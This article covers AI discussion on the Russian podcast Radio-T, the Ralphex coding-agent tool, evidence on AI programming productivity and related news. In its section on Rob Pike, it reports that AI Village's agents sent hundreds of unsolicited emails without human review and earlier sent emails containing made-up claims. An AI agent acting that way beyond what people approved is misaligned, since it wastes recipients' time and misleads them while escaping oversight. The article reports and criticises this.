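# Grigory Bakunov and AI on the Radio-T podcast

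## Radio-T, its hosts and the record of what they say about AI

Radio-T (in Russian, Радио-Т) is a weekly Russian-language podcast about technology. Apple Podcasts lists five hosts, all under pseudonyms: Umputun, Bobuk, Gray, Ksenks and Alek.sys. Bobuk is Grigory Bakunov. Umputun also writes open-source software and a blog. Each Saturday the hosts discuss news, articles and software for about two hours, then turn to topics that listeners have proposed. They published episode 1000 on 14 February 2026.

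Artificial intelligence filled roughly a third of the podcast's running time in the winter of 2025–26, though the share varied widely from week to week. The public record of these conversations shows to the second when the hosts moved on to a new AI model, but it contains little about who said what. This makes it hard to tell what Bakunov in particular thinks about AI.

### The age of the show and the people on it

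The podcast catalogues give no reliable founding date. Pod Engine's analytics page *Радио-Т* lists the show as publishing since 25 May 2024, with 103 episodes by mid-May 2026. The show must be older, because My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of Радио-Т* dates episode 918 to 13 July 2024, only seven weeks later. The two figures are consistent if the current feed holds only the last two years. At one episode a week, episode 911 would have come out on 25 May 2024, and episodes 911 to 1013, the last dated 16 May 2026, make exactly 103. Older recordings are presumably in a second feed, "Радио-Т Архивы" (Radio-T Archives), which Apple Podcasts lists under the same five names.

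The episode numbers can be used to estimate roughly when the podcast really started. In the 83 weeks between episode 918 and episode 1000, the hosts published 82 episodes, skipping only Saturday, 10 August 2024. If they had kept that pace from the first episode, they would have started in the autumn of 2006, or earlier if they took longer breaks in the early years. On that estimate, they had been recording for about sixteen years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

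The catalogues have even less information about the hosts. They list pseudonyms without legal names or biographies, so readers can't tell from them what Bakunov has worked on, or whether he has built AI systems or only used them. That background affects how much weight his opinion of a new model deserves.

Gray's identity is uncertain. The likely candidate is Sergey Petrenko, who has talked about AI on his own podcast, "IT мысли" (IT Thoughts). In *168*, Petrenko (2025) spends 35 minutes on "AI against programmers". The episode's description presents programming as the last craft of the digital age, now going through its industrial revolution, and raises the question of where every programmer will end up. The episode would be a useful statement of Gray's position if the two men are the same, but its description mentions neither Gray nor Radio-T. Without a firmer link, the argument can be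 attributed only to Petrenko.

### What an episode leaves behind

The record of an episode consists of the audio, a chat log and show notes that list the topics and their starting times. The notes for episode 993, of 27 December 2025, are typical. After a 14-minute introduction, the hosts looked back on the podcast's year, then on the year in large language models. They spent 38 minutes on exe.dev, which the notes describe as strange and raw but interesting. They then discussed the programmer Rob Pike's attack on AI, the idea of machines gaining minds without anyone noticing, and an argument against small software frameworks. After that they covered news of an outage at the self-driving car company Waymo and a security hole in the database MongoDB. They reached the listeners' topics ("Темы слушателей") at 2:25:44.

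That last entry is a single line in the notes, whatever the audience asked about. It has a start time but no end time, so the notes do not show how long the hosts spent on it or how much of it concerned AI. The notes are just as uninformative about the introduction, which can last one minute or a full hour.

Whoever writes the notes types quickly and makes jokes. A February 2026 entry on managing memory for an AI tool misspells its first two words. In the same episode, the title of a segment about job cuts at the payments company Block translates as "Block fired half its idlers because of AI". These entries are labels for finding a place in a recording, so they are poor evidence of anyone's considered opinion.

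### Large language models and coding agents

Many of the titles are written for listeners who know two kinds of software. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including program code. In training, the system repeatedly predicts the next small piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The LLM answers a request by generating one piece at a time, each depending on everything before it. The LLMs that appear most often in the notes are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

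In an ordinary chat, the user copies the LLM's code into a project, runs it and reports what went wrong. A coding agent is a program that lets the LLM do these steps itself by reading the project, editing files and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best-known examples. After the user describes a task, the LLM requests one of these actions. The program carries it out and returns the result, often an error message, which the LLM uses to choose its next step. This repeats until the LLM marks the task complete or the user stops it.

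The main constraint on this cycle is the limited size of the context, the text an LLM can use while it works. A large project does not fit, so an agent must choose what to read, and over a long job it can lose information from earlier steps. This explains why some of the show's AI segments sound like housekeeping. According to its notes on Apple Podcasts, episode 1000 had one segment on Plannotator, an add-on for Claude Code, and another on preparing text for agents in Markdown, a simple text format.

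### How much of the show is about AI

Each segment lasts until the next one begins, so the starting times can be used to measure how much time the podcast spends on AI. The figures below compare the total length of segments whose titles refer to AI, directly or through a company, person or product in the field, with the time before listeners' topics.

Three segments of episode 993 qualify: the review of LLMs in 2025 (13 minutes 4 seconds), the one on Pike (19 minutes 18 seconds) and the one on machine minds (8 minutes 23 seconds). They total 40 minutes 45 seconds of 2 hours 25 minutes 44 seconds, or 28%. The share is lower in episode 1003, from March 2026. A segment on the Mac utility Raycast, which according to its title had also drifted into AI "slop" (a dismissive word for low-quality AI output), took 7 minutes 36 seconds, and one on the release of GPT-5.4 took 9 minutes 43 seconds. They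 total 17 minutes 19 seconds of 1 hour 49 minutes 11 seconds, or 16%.

The same method works for most of the episodes in between. Apple Podcasts has the notes for episodes 994, 997, 998 and 999. The notes for 999 list no listeners' topics, so its count stops at the start of the final segment, "A journey into the depths of AI". Where a catalogue gives no exact date, the date in the table is inferred from the podcast's weekly schedule.

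| Episode | Date | Introduction | AI segments | Time before listeners' topics | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 993 | 27 December 2025 | 13:59 | 40:45 | 2:25:44 | 28% |
| 994 | 3 January 2026 | 46:56 | 0:00 | 1:59:58 | 0% |
| 997 | 24 January 2026 | 25:39 | 0:00 | 1:56:51 | 0% |
| 998 | 31 January 2026 | 33:28 | 54:33 | 1:54:44 | 48% |
| 999 | 7 February 2026 | 13:05 | 1:57:54 | 2:10:59 (to last segment) | 90% |
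| 1000 | 14 February 2026 | 1:01 | 1:04:08 | 1:52:33 | 57% |
| 1001 | 21 February 2026 | 2:58 | 48:43 | 1:58:22 | 41% |
| 1002 | 28 February 2026 | 22:57 | 1:12:52 | 2:15:48 | 54% |
| 1003 | 7 March 2026 | 1:00:39 | 17:19 | 1:49:11 | 16% |

In the eight episodes other than 999, AI takes up 4 hours 58 minutes out of 16 hours 13 minutes, or 31%. Much of the variation between episodes is probably due to the news. In episode 999 the hosts had two new models to discuss, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and spent 39 minutes on the first. Four weeks later Apple had new laptops out, and AI got only two short segments.

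These percentages are imprecise because the introductions, which take up 21% of the time across the eight episodes, may include talk about AI. Episode 1003 is the clearest example. Its first hour is labelled only "introduction", so AI's share of the episode could be anywhere from 16%, if the hosts never mentioned it in that hour, to 71%, if they talked about nothing else.

The percentages also depend on judgements about titles. Episode 993 rises from 28% to 37% if the Waymo outage counts as an AI story, which is reasonable because Waymo runs driverless cars. Episode 998 falls from 48% to 33% without its segment on the job market, whose title includes the remark that AI has nothing to do with the market's troubles. The zeros are the least reliable entries. Episode 997 spent 23 minutes on "the ten-year cycle of getting rid of programmers", and it is hard to imagine five technologists discussing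 that in January 2026 without mentioning coding agents. The 35 minutes that episode 994 spent on "the myth of a 90% cost reduction" may also have included some discussion of AI.

The table covers ten weeks, with episodes 995 and 996 missing, so it cannot show whether the hosts talk about AI more than they used to. That comparison needs notes from before ChatGPT. The table also doesn't show what the hosts think. In the nineteen minutes on Rob Pike's attack, all five could have agreed with him, all five could have disagreed, or two could have argued while the rest said little.

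### Crediting a view to a host

A view can be attributed to a particular host only if a recording, a transcript or the host's own writing supports it. The show notes never name a speaker, so they establish only which subjects the hosts discussed in a given episode and for how long.

The job-market segment in episode 998 shows why the rule has to be strict. Its title translates as "What is wrong with the job market, and why AI has nothing to do with it". That could be the hosts' position, but it could equally be the headline of an article they planned to criticize, or one host's thesis that the others rejected. The opinion therefore can't be attributed to anyone until someone listens to the recording.

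Transcripts are scarce, and Pod Engine has them for only five of its 103 episodes. A transcript is useful here only if it labels the speakers, because the show has five hosts and it is otherwise unclear who said what. The chat log records what people typed, so it omits the hosts' spoken arguments.

Pod Engine also publishes short machine-written summaries that attach names to episodes, but the names are not credible. The summary for episode 1011 lists Dmitry Zavalishin as the host and Alexey Fedorov as the guest. The next week's lists Dmitry Sanakoev and Alexey Kopytov, and a week after that the guest's surname is Kopylov. None of these people is on the feed's list. "Alexey" may be a garbled form of "Alek.sys", but that is a guess, and the names are too inconsistent to be a basis for attributing opinions to anyone. The summaries do help with finding episodes. For example, the one for 1013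 mentions changes to Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, which a listener can then check against the audio.

A host's own writing is the easiest evidence to use because the opinions are clearly the host's own, and Umputun has written the most. On his blog, he writes in the first person and takes clear positions. In September 2023, a week after moving his sites to the internet company Cloudflare, he called it "a pretty solid set of services" with some quirks. In another post, he explained how he restored the podcasts of Echo of Moscow, a radio station that closed in March 2022. He has also written about working with coding agents.

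Neither the show notes nor the podcast catalogues contain a statement about AI that can be credited to Bakunov. He may well have given his opinion of every model in the table, but if he did, it is in the audio, where he is one of five speakers in a two-hour conversation.

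## How useful AI is to programmers

No known article or interview gives Bakunov's opinion of AI as a programming tool. In a conference talk he gave as an executive at Yandex, the Russian search company, he named artificial intelligence among the major trends of the coming years, along with blockchain and the internet of things, according to ForkLog's *Yandex Technology Distribution Executive Praises the Blockchain Technology*. That forecast is too general to show whether he uses code completion, chatbots or coding agents, or whether he has changed his mind about them. The most likely places to find his opinion are the podcast's recordings and his Telegram channel.

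Umputun's position is much easier to establish, because he has published estimates of how much AI speeds up his work and has built a tool, Ralphex, around the way he uses AI.

### Umputun's estimates

Umputun wrote in *How I use AI agents in 2026* (2026) that he began with Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code in the editor. He still finds it useful as smarter autocomplete. He moved on to chatbots once they were good enough to help with programming, which he tentatively dates to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. He worked by copy and paste, so he could show the LLM only part of a project and had to hope it was enough. He put the gain in speed at 10–20%, while other programmers were claiming that chatbots had doubled theirs. In February 2026 he still thought his estimate was about right.

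Coding agents removed most of the copying. Umputun tried several early agents, including Cursor and Aider, but found that they lost context, gave unpredictable results or were awkward to use. Claude Code won him over in early 2025. He estimates that agents bring a two- to threefold improvement and rejects claims of tenfold gains. In his experience, agents move the programmer's effort from writing code to planning it, but they still need a person.

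These are one programmer's impressions. He gives no timings of similar tasks with and without AI, and he doesn't say whether "two to three times" means hours per feature, features per month or something else. He also expected the essay to be out of date within six months, but two to three times is his latest known estimate.

### How Ralphex works

Before he wrote Ralphex, Umputun ran Claude Code by hand. He approved a detailed plan and told the agent to start on the first task. The agent proposed a smaller plan for that task and, once he confirmed it, wrote the code. He then ran the tests and sometimes asked Codex for a second opinion. When Codex found mistakes, he copied its comments back into Claude Code. His part was mostly mechanical, so he decided to automate it.

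Umputun's solution is based on what programmers call the Ralph loop, which starts a new agent for each task until no tasks are left. His first version was a Python script of 70–80 lines. It grew to 300–400 lines as he added logs, limits on how long it could run and a way to pass knowledge from one session to the next. He then used the script to rewrite itself in the Go language, and continued to use Ralphex for its own development.

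According to the documentation of Ralphex, a full run has these steps:

1. The user writes a plan, often with an agent's help, and approves it. The plan is a text file that divides the work into tasks with checkboxes and lists the commands for testing the code.
2. Ralphex finds the first unfinished task and gives it to a new Claude Code session. After the agent writes the code and the tests run, Ralphex ticks the checkboxes and commits the changes, which saves them as a step in the project's history. It then starts the next task.
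3. Once all the tasks are complete, five agents review the code at the same time. One looks for bugs and security holes, and another compares the code with its stated goals. The other three check the tests, the documentation and whether the code is needlessly complicated. Claude verifies their findings and fixes the problems it confirms.
4. Codex reviews the code independently. Claude fixes the problems it accepts and Codex looks again, until no issues remain or the run reaches a limit.
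5. Two agents make a final check for serious faults.

Each task gets a new session because an agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up. By the tenth task in a single session, the context may still contain files, error messages and abandoned attempts from the first nine, most of them irrelevant to the tenth. Claude Code compresses the context when it is nearly full, but Umputun found that this was slow and did not improve the result. A new session starts with the plan, the current code and the notes that Ralphex passes along, so anything it needs to know about earlier tasks must be in one of those.

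This arrangement also lets one mistake in the plan spoil a whole run, which is the only thing about the method that Umputun says bothers him. Suppose the plan for an online shop stores each address with the customer instead of with the order. The first session builds the database that way. The second finds that the database matches the plan and builds the order page on it. Later sessions add invoices and tests. The tests pass because the agents wrote them from the same plan, but when a customer updates her address, it changes on all her old invoices too. The reviewing agents may also miss the error if they rely on the plan to understand the goal. A user who spots it in time can pause the run, correct the plan and have Ralphex repeat the current task, but will still have to repair what earlier sessions built.

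Umputun's remedy is to put more effort into planning. He compares the human's role to that of a senior programmer who tells a junior what to do and what result to aim for, and he thinks this role is growing. Petrenko, who may be Gray, made a less comforting comparison, to an industrial revolution. Ralphex does resemble a small factory, in that it splits the work into steps and ends with an inspection. The two comparisons are compatible, since a factory can make its foremen more important while employing fewer craftsmen. Neither is enough to predict what happens to programmers overall, which depends on how much more software people want once it is cheap to make.

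### Why finished tasks are a poor measure

Umputun's figures for Ralphex seem at first to contradict his own estimate of a two- to threefold increase. A typical task, as he uses the term, is a whole plan with 10–15 subtasks, which Ralphex carries out in 60–90 minutes. He could finish one or two of these a day when he ran Claude Code by hand, and he can finish five to ten with Ralphex. That is a fivefold increase if the low and high ends of the two ranges correspond.

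The two figures have different starting points, however. Umputun was already using Claude Code when he finished one or two tasks a day, so the fivefold increase compares automated agents with agents he supervised. His figure of two to three times appears to compare programming with and without agents. If both figures measured overall productivity, a twofold gain from supervised agents and a further fivefold gain from Ralphex would multiply to the tenfold gain he rejects.

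The task count also leaves out much of the human work. The 60–90 minutes are the time Ralphex spends running. Someone has to decide what to build and write the plan beforehand, and check the result afterwards. Suppose a feature used to take ten hours, four for planning and checking and six for carrying out the plan. If Ralphex does the six hours' work five times as fast, the feature takes 5.2 hours, and the programmer is 1.9 times as fast. Even if Ralphex did that work instantly, the feature would take four hours, making the programmer 2.5 times as fast. The programmer Simon Willison has noticed the same limit, and lists "The bottleneck has moved to testing" as a point in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (2026).

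The higher end of Umputun's range, ten tasks, is also demanding. Run one after another, they would take 10 to 15 hours, so he would have to run several at once to finish in a normal working day. He still has to prepare a plan for each.

Programmers also choose different tasks when AI makes the work faster. antirez, the creator of the database Redis, reported finishing four tasks with AI "in hours instead of weeks". For one, he added support for international text to linenoise, his small library, and built a new way of testing it. He had always wanted to do this but had found it hard to justify for a side project. AI may well have made that job more than ten times faster, but the job was evidently not worth weeks of his time, since he hadn't already done it. A programmer can therefore finish a task ten times faster without becoming ten times as productive.

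Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, reported submitting 22 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in one day and 27 the day before, according to the news article *No longer writing code*. Claude wrote all of them. A pull request can add a major feature or just correct a typo, so the totals don't show how much Cherny accomplished.

Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that LLMs read and write, is worse still. According to Pod Engine, Amazon's token-based metrics came up in episode 1013. Its one-line summary doesn't include details of Amazon's system or the hosts' opinions of it. The general problem is that a token count measures how much AI a programmer has used. An agent that goes in circles for seven hours uses more tokens than one that solves the same problem in an hour.

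### What controlled trials found

Most of these estimates depend on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. Umputun, for example, thinks running one of his plans by hand would take three to four times as long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how reliable such guesses are in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

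This result casts doubt on Umputun's estimate of a 10–20% gain from chatbots. The developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Umputun made an error of the same size, chatbots were slowing him down. The same correction would reduce his estimate for agents from two to three times to roughly 1.3 to 2 times, which is still a substantial gain. There is no particular reason to think his error was the same, but this shows how much of a self-reported gain can be illusory.

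The tools have also improved since that trial. According to Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, agents began to solve much harder programming problems in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but the margins of error for both groups included no gain.

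METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. Developers who ran several agents at once were also hard to time. Umputun often works this way, so his productivity would be hard to measure in such a trial even if he agreed to take part.

Koltunov (2026), in *AI Coding Tools in Practice*, put the gain at 25–40% after his JavaScript team tested AI tools on production code, and he too rejected the tenfold claims. A team's test of itself is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but all the measured gains are well below tenfold and also below the two to three times that Umputun estimates. Umputun's figure could be right for him, since he uses newer models than METR's first trial did and has built a tool to fit his own habits, but these measurements don't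 confirm it.

### The rewrite of Bun

The strongest evidence for much larger gains comes from Bun, another topic of episode 1013. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic owns it, and Claude Code depends on it. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage much of the memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before a program runs. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to convert it to Rust by hand.

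Sumner rewrote Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days with Anthropic's model Fable, as Gergely Orosz recounts in *The Pulse*. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a 600-line guide. He tried the guide on three of the 1,448 files and had separate sessions criticize the results. When he then ran the agents on the whole project, they began undoing one another's unfinished work within two minutes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided 64 agents among four copies of the project.

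The agents translated everything in about two days, but the result did not compile. They fixed around 16,000 errors in about 12 hours, mostly overnight, and needed most of the remaining time to get Bun's existing tests to run and pass. The method has a lot in common with Ralphex, because an expert prepared written instructions, agents did the job in pieces and other agents reviewed their work.

Three engineers would work about 690 days in a year, roughly sixty times Sumner's 11 days. The saving in money is far smaller. The tokens cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, an amount Orosz equates with the annual base salary of one engineer at a mid-tier American company. Three such salaries come to $495,000, so the tokens cost about a third as much as the engineers would, not counting Sumner's time.

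Translation also suits agents unusually well. Sumner's old code already defined what the new code should do, and a large set of existing tests could expose mistakes in his instructions. Gergely Orosz thinks anyone repeating the project would need such tests, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend heavily. Few everyday programming jobs come with a complete working example of the finished product. Umputun has to work out in advance what the new code should do, and an error in his plan can pass through every later stage. Sumner also says his team would never have attempted the conversion by hand, so, as with antirez's library, counting the hours saved overstates the value gained.

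Bun is therefore a good reason to doubt any general limit on what agents can do, and a tenfold gain is clearly possible on the right project. But Bun is much weaker evidence against Umputun's estimate for a programmer's work as a whole.

### The price of unattended agents

Umputun's estimates cover time but not money, and the cost of running Ralphex became less predictable in 2026. Episode 1013 covered changes to the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Anthropic had announced that from 15 June 2026, Claude subscribers' unattended use would draw on a separate monthly credit. The new rule covered Ralphex because it starts Claude Code in a mode that runs without a user present. According to Ralphex's documentation, the credit for Claude Max subscribers was $200. People who already paid Anthropic per token could continue as before.

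The documentation gives subscribers several ways to adapt. Light users could stay within the credit. Others could carry out their plans in an ordinary interactive session, using a different set of add-ons by Umputun. They could also use a wrapper, a program that operates an interactive session for them, though Anthropic might block it. Or they could have Codex do all the work under an OpenAI subscription. Ralphex then skips the independent review in step 4, one of its main safeguards, because a model is less likely to catch mistakes in its own work.

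It is unclear whether Anthropic introduced the new billing on schedule. By 4 June, eleven days before the change was due, the documentation already described it as having happened.

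## AI news and the risks the hosts discuss

The show notes contain no comments by Bakunov or any other host on the stories below. But some of them set off public arguments elsewhere, which give a good idea of the points in dispute.

### Rob Pike's thank-you email

Rob Pike co-created the programming language Go and UTF-8, the usual way computers store text in the world's alphabets. On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 emailed him to thank him for more than four decades of work. Pike replied with obscenities on the social network Bluesky. He accused the people responsible of ruining the planet and society, spending trillions on unrecyclable equipment, and then having their "vile machines" thank him for "striving for simpler software".

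Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the incident from the project's logs. The agent belonged to AI Village, an experiment by the nonprofit Sage. In it, several agents, each with a computer and an email account, share a group chat and pursue an open-ended goal for hours a day. Their goal that day was "Do random acts of kindness".

Pike was the agent's third recipient, after the language designers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum. The agent found his email address through GitHub, where adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change reveals the author's email. Its sessions kept ending before it had finished, so it typed the address, subject and body in separate sessions. Six minutes after reporting that it had found the address, it reported that it had sent the message and that its sent folder had grown from 58 to 59 messages.

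The risk in this case is that AI agents act without supervision. Nobody at Sage chose Pike or read the email before it went out. According to AI Village's summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, the agents sent "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". Van Rossum and the programmer Dan Abramov also complained.

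Sage had already seen its agents do something similar. In November it reported that they had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or made-up claims, but the agents had also invented most of the addresses. Willison thinks Sage focused on the wrong problem by dwelling on the mistakes, because even a flawless email would have taken up a stranger's time without any person deciding that it was worth it.

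Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied that the agents need email to attempt real tasks, such as running a shop or organizing an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that Sage should probably have acted sooner. Sage has now told the agents not to send unsolicited email. This looks like a weak safeguard, because LLMs don't always follow instructions. Willison at first thought Sage should disable the agents' email accounts instead, but then realized that agents with a web browser could sign up for free email elsewhere. Sage could limit which websites they reach, but that would also limit the real-world tasks it wants to study.

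Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, disagreed about who was to blame. One pointed out that nobody had intended to thank Pike or spam anyone. Another argued that whoever runs a program that can send email is responsible for what it sends. The second view is more convincing here, because Sage set the goal, provided the accounts and knew what had happened in November. Some people blamed Anthropic because the email carried its model's name, but Anthropic had no part in the experiment.

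They also disagreed about Pike's anger. Some called it hypocritical because he had worked for years at Google, which uses a huge amount of energy. One commenter claimed that a single car trip can use more energy than most ChatGPT users' queries in a year. Neither objection rebuts Pike's complaint, because he could be inconsistent and still be right, and he was complaining about the industry's total spending, not the resources used for one email.

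The segment's title, "Rob Pike against AI", suggests that the hosts discussed this wider attack as well as the email. Umputun has a personal interest in the subject because he wrote Ralphex in Go, which Pike helped create, and uses Ralphex to run the kind of software Pike was cursing. That could have made him more sympathetic to Pike or more defensive.

### Machines that might have minds

The hosts then turned to a segment titled "They will gain reason and we won't notice". The notes give no author or publication for the article behind it, which remains unidentified. Its general subject is fairly clearly uncertainty about machine minds, but the Russian word *razum* ("reason") can mean either intelligence or having a mind.

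Intelligence is much easier to notice than consciousness, because people can give a machine problems and see whether it solves them. LLMs learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so they can describe feelings convincingly whether or not they have any. The email to Pike expressed "deep gratitude", but an LLM instructed to be kind could write that in either case. A denial would be no more informative, since developers can train an LLM to deny having feelings. A machine could therefore become conscious without people being able to tell from what it says.

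The main reply is that this shows a hidden mind is possible, not that it is likely. Training already explains why the agent wrote the email, so a sceptic sees no need to add real gratitude. That reasoning is not decisive either, because a complete account of the nerve cells involved when a person says thank you might not mention gratitude, and the person could still feel it. To settle the question, researchers would need to know which internal processes produce a mind, and they have no agreed theory of that.

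In response to AI Village's agents, Willison wrote that true agency is the one thing AI agents can never have, while a Hacker News commenter compared them to "weird alien children" setting up their own society. Neither offered a way to test their view.

### The stalled Waymo cars

The Waymo segment was about dependence on automated systems. Its title translates roughly as "Waymo's crash brought everything to a standstill", but the disruption began with a power cut. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire left about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco without electricity, and traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road and worsened the congestion, and the company paused its service.

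Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo, they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights on the day of the blackout. A car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that its plan is safe. During the blackout, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars had to wait.

In an invented example, the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute from a fleet of 800 cars. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute, which the staff can easily handle. If each car asks every five minutes, 160 arrive per minute, four times as many as the staff can answer. Because the cars all rely on the same staff, they can block many junctions at once, unlike a single hesitant human driver.

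One Hacker News commenter compared AI Village to putting a poorly tested self-driving car into general traffic. Waymo's self-driving cars, however, got stuck because they asked for human input, whereas AI Village's agent acted without any. Human supervision prevents some mistakes, but only if enough people are available when many machines need help.

### Raycast and slop

Raycast is a Mac launcher that lets users open programs, find files and run commands by pressing a shortcut and typing a few letters. The title of the March 2026 segment on Apple Podcasts is a complaint that Raycast, too, had drifted into AI slop. The risk is falling quality, but the notes contain no details of what had gone wrong.

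The developers may have used AI to write code that made Raycast slower or less reliable, in which case users would see crashes and bugs. Or they may have added AI features that users didn't want in a tool they liked for being quick and simple. That complaint could be fair even if every feature worked perfectly.

The word "too" suggests that Raycast was not the first established program to add AI. In December the hosts had discussed Firefox's plan to become an AI browser. In a second Hacker News thread about Pike, a commenter argued that if AI features were useful, people would choose them without companies having to impose them. This is an exaggeration, because companies also turn useful features on by default, but it does explain why users resent the change.

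Pike's email shows that slop can be fluent. Willison thinks a thank-you note from an AI system can't feel meaningful, however well written it is. Another commenter argued that someone who automates a thank-you note treats it as not worth their own time, yet expects the recipient to take the time to read it. Software can have the same imbalance, because AI makes a new feature easy to add, but every user still has to learn it, ignore it or find out how to turn it off.

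### New models and the companies behind them

OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026 with Pro and Thinking versions, according to Metacast's *#236*. The hosts spent less than ten minutes on it, which was typical of the releases they covered that winter, though Claude Opus 4.6 got a much longer segment. According to Apple Podcasts, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each got about six minutes in December, and GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for programming, got twelve. In the GPT-5.2 episode, the hosts spent more time on OpenAI's quiet addition of "skills", sets of instructions that an agent can load for particular tasks, than on the model itself, and they returned to skills a week later. In this small sample, they gave more time to what programmers could do with the models than to general releases.

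The review of LLMs in 2025 came a week after the last of those December segments and lasted thirteen minutes. The notes do not list the models or events it covered. Any verdict on the models would have dated quickly. Willison noted in *481 posts tagged “openai”* (2026) that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol by late 2026, and he put Astra's price at 80% of its predecessor's.

Company news is less prominent in episode 1003. Metacast's list for about the same time includes a $110 billion investment in OpenAI, departures from OpenAI and a lawsuit alleging that Gemini contributed to a suicide. None of these got a titled segment on Radio-T, although the hosts may have mentioned them in the hour-long introduction.

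The hosts discussed Anthropic's partnership with SpaceX in episode 1012, dated 9 May 2026. Anthropic had agreed to lease Colossus 1, one of Elon Musk's AI data centres, according to AI For Humans' *Elon Musk Just Teamed Up With Anthropic and Claude Dropped A TON* (2026). Months earlier, Musk had accused Anthropic of hating Western civilization, but he now said he had spent time with its senior team and was impressed. SpaceXAI, his AI company, had moved its training to Colossus 2, so it could rent out Colossus 1.

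The machine-written summary on Pod Engine calls the partnership "surprising". The deal makes commercial sense for both sides, but it makes Anthropic depend on a competitor for some of its computing power. If the two companies fell out, Anthropic might have less capacity for its customers, including users of Claude Code and therefore of Ralphex. How serious that would be depends on the lease terms and how quickly Anthropic could find computers elsewhere.

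### Jobs, regulation, control and access

Job loss comes up more often than any other AI risk in the notes for seven episodes from this period: 991, 992, 993, 997, 998, 1002 and 1003. Four of them have a segment on job loss or a closely related subject. The earliest segment, in December 2025, was called "AI panic among juniors". Umputun compares his own role to a senior programmer's, with an agent doing the junior's work, which suggests one reason for the panic.

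In January the hosts discussed the "ten-year cycle of getting rid of programmers". The title presumably refers to the argument that every decade brings a technology that is supposed to make programmers unnecessary, and that programmers survive it. This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that the profession will end. It is less reassuring about junior jobs, because earlier tools could not write and test a whole program from a description.

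The other two titles seem to contradict each other, but both could be true. According to the title of January's job-market segment, AI was not behind the market's troubles, while according to February's title about Block, on Apple Podcasts, AI was the reason for the company's cuts. AI can replace people at one company while something else causes the wider market's troubles. A company can also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Block's case alone can't show which explanation applies more widely.

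In the second Hacker News thread about Pike, one commenter wrote that programmers had always automated other people's jobs and objected only now that their own were at risk. Another replied that someone of Pike's ability was in no danger of losing work to AI, and that his disgust at the email was reasonable. This is a good defence of Pike, but it doesn't apply to junior programmers, who have more to lose.

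None of the seven episodes has a titled segment on AI regulation. The closest is a joke in episode 1002 about California checking the age of people who use refrigerators. Loss of human control comes up indirectly, through Pike's email and the segment on machine minds. Episode 998 had a long segment on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its title on Apple Podcasts, about Moltbook blowing up the internet "for some reason", sounds more puzzled than alarmed.

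None of the seven episodes has a titled segment on Russian speakers' access to AI either. The subject matters to part of the audience because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in Russia. Episode 1002 included "Claude for Open Source", but that title concerns access for a group of programmers. Listeners may have raised the problem in the closing part of an episode.
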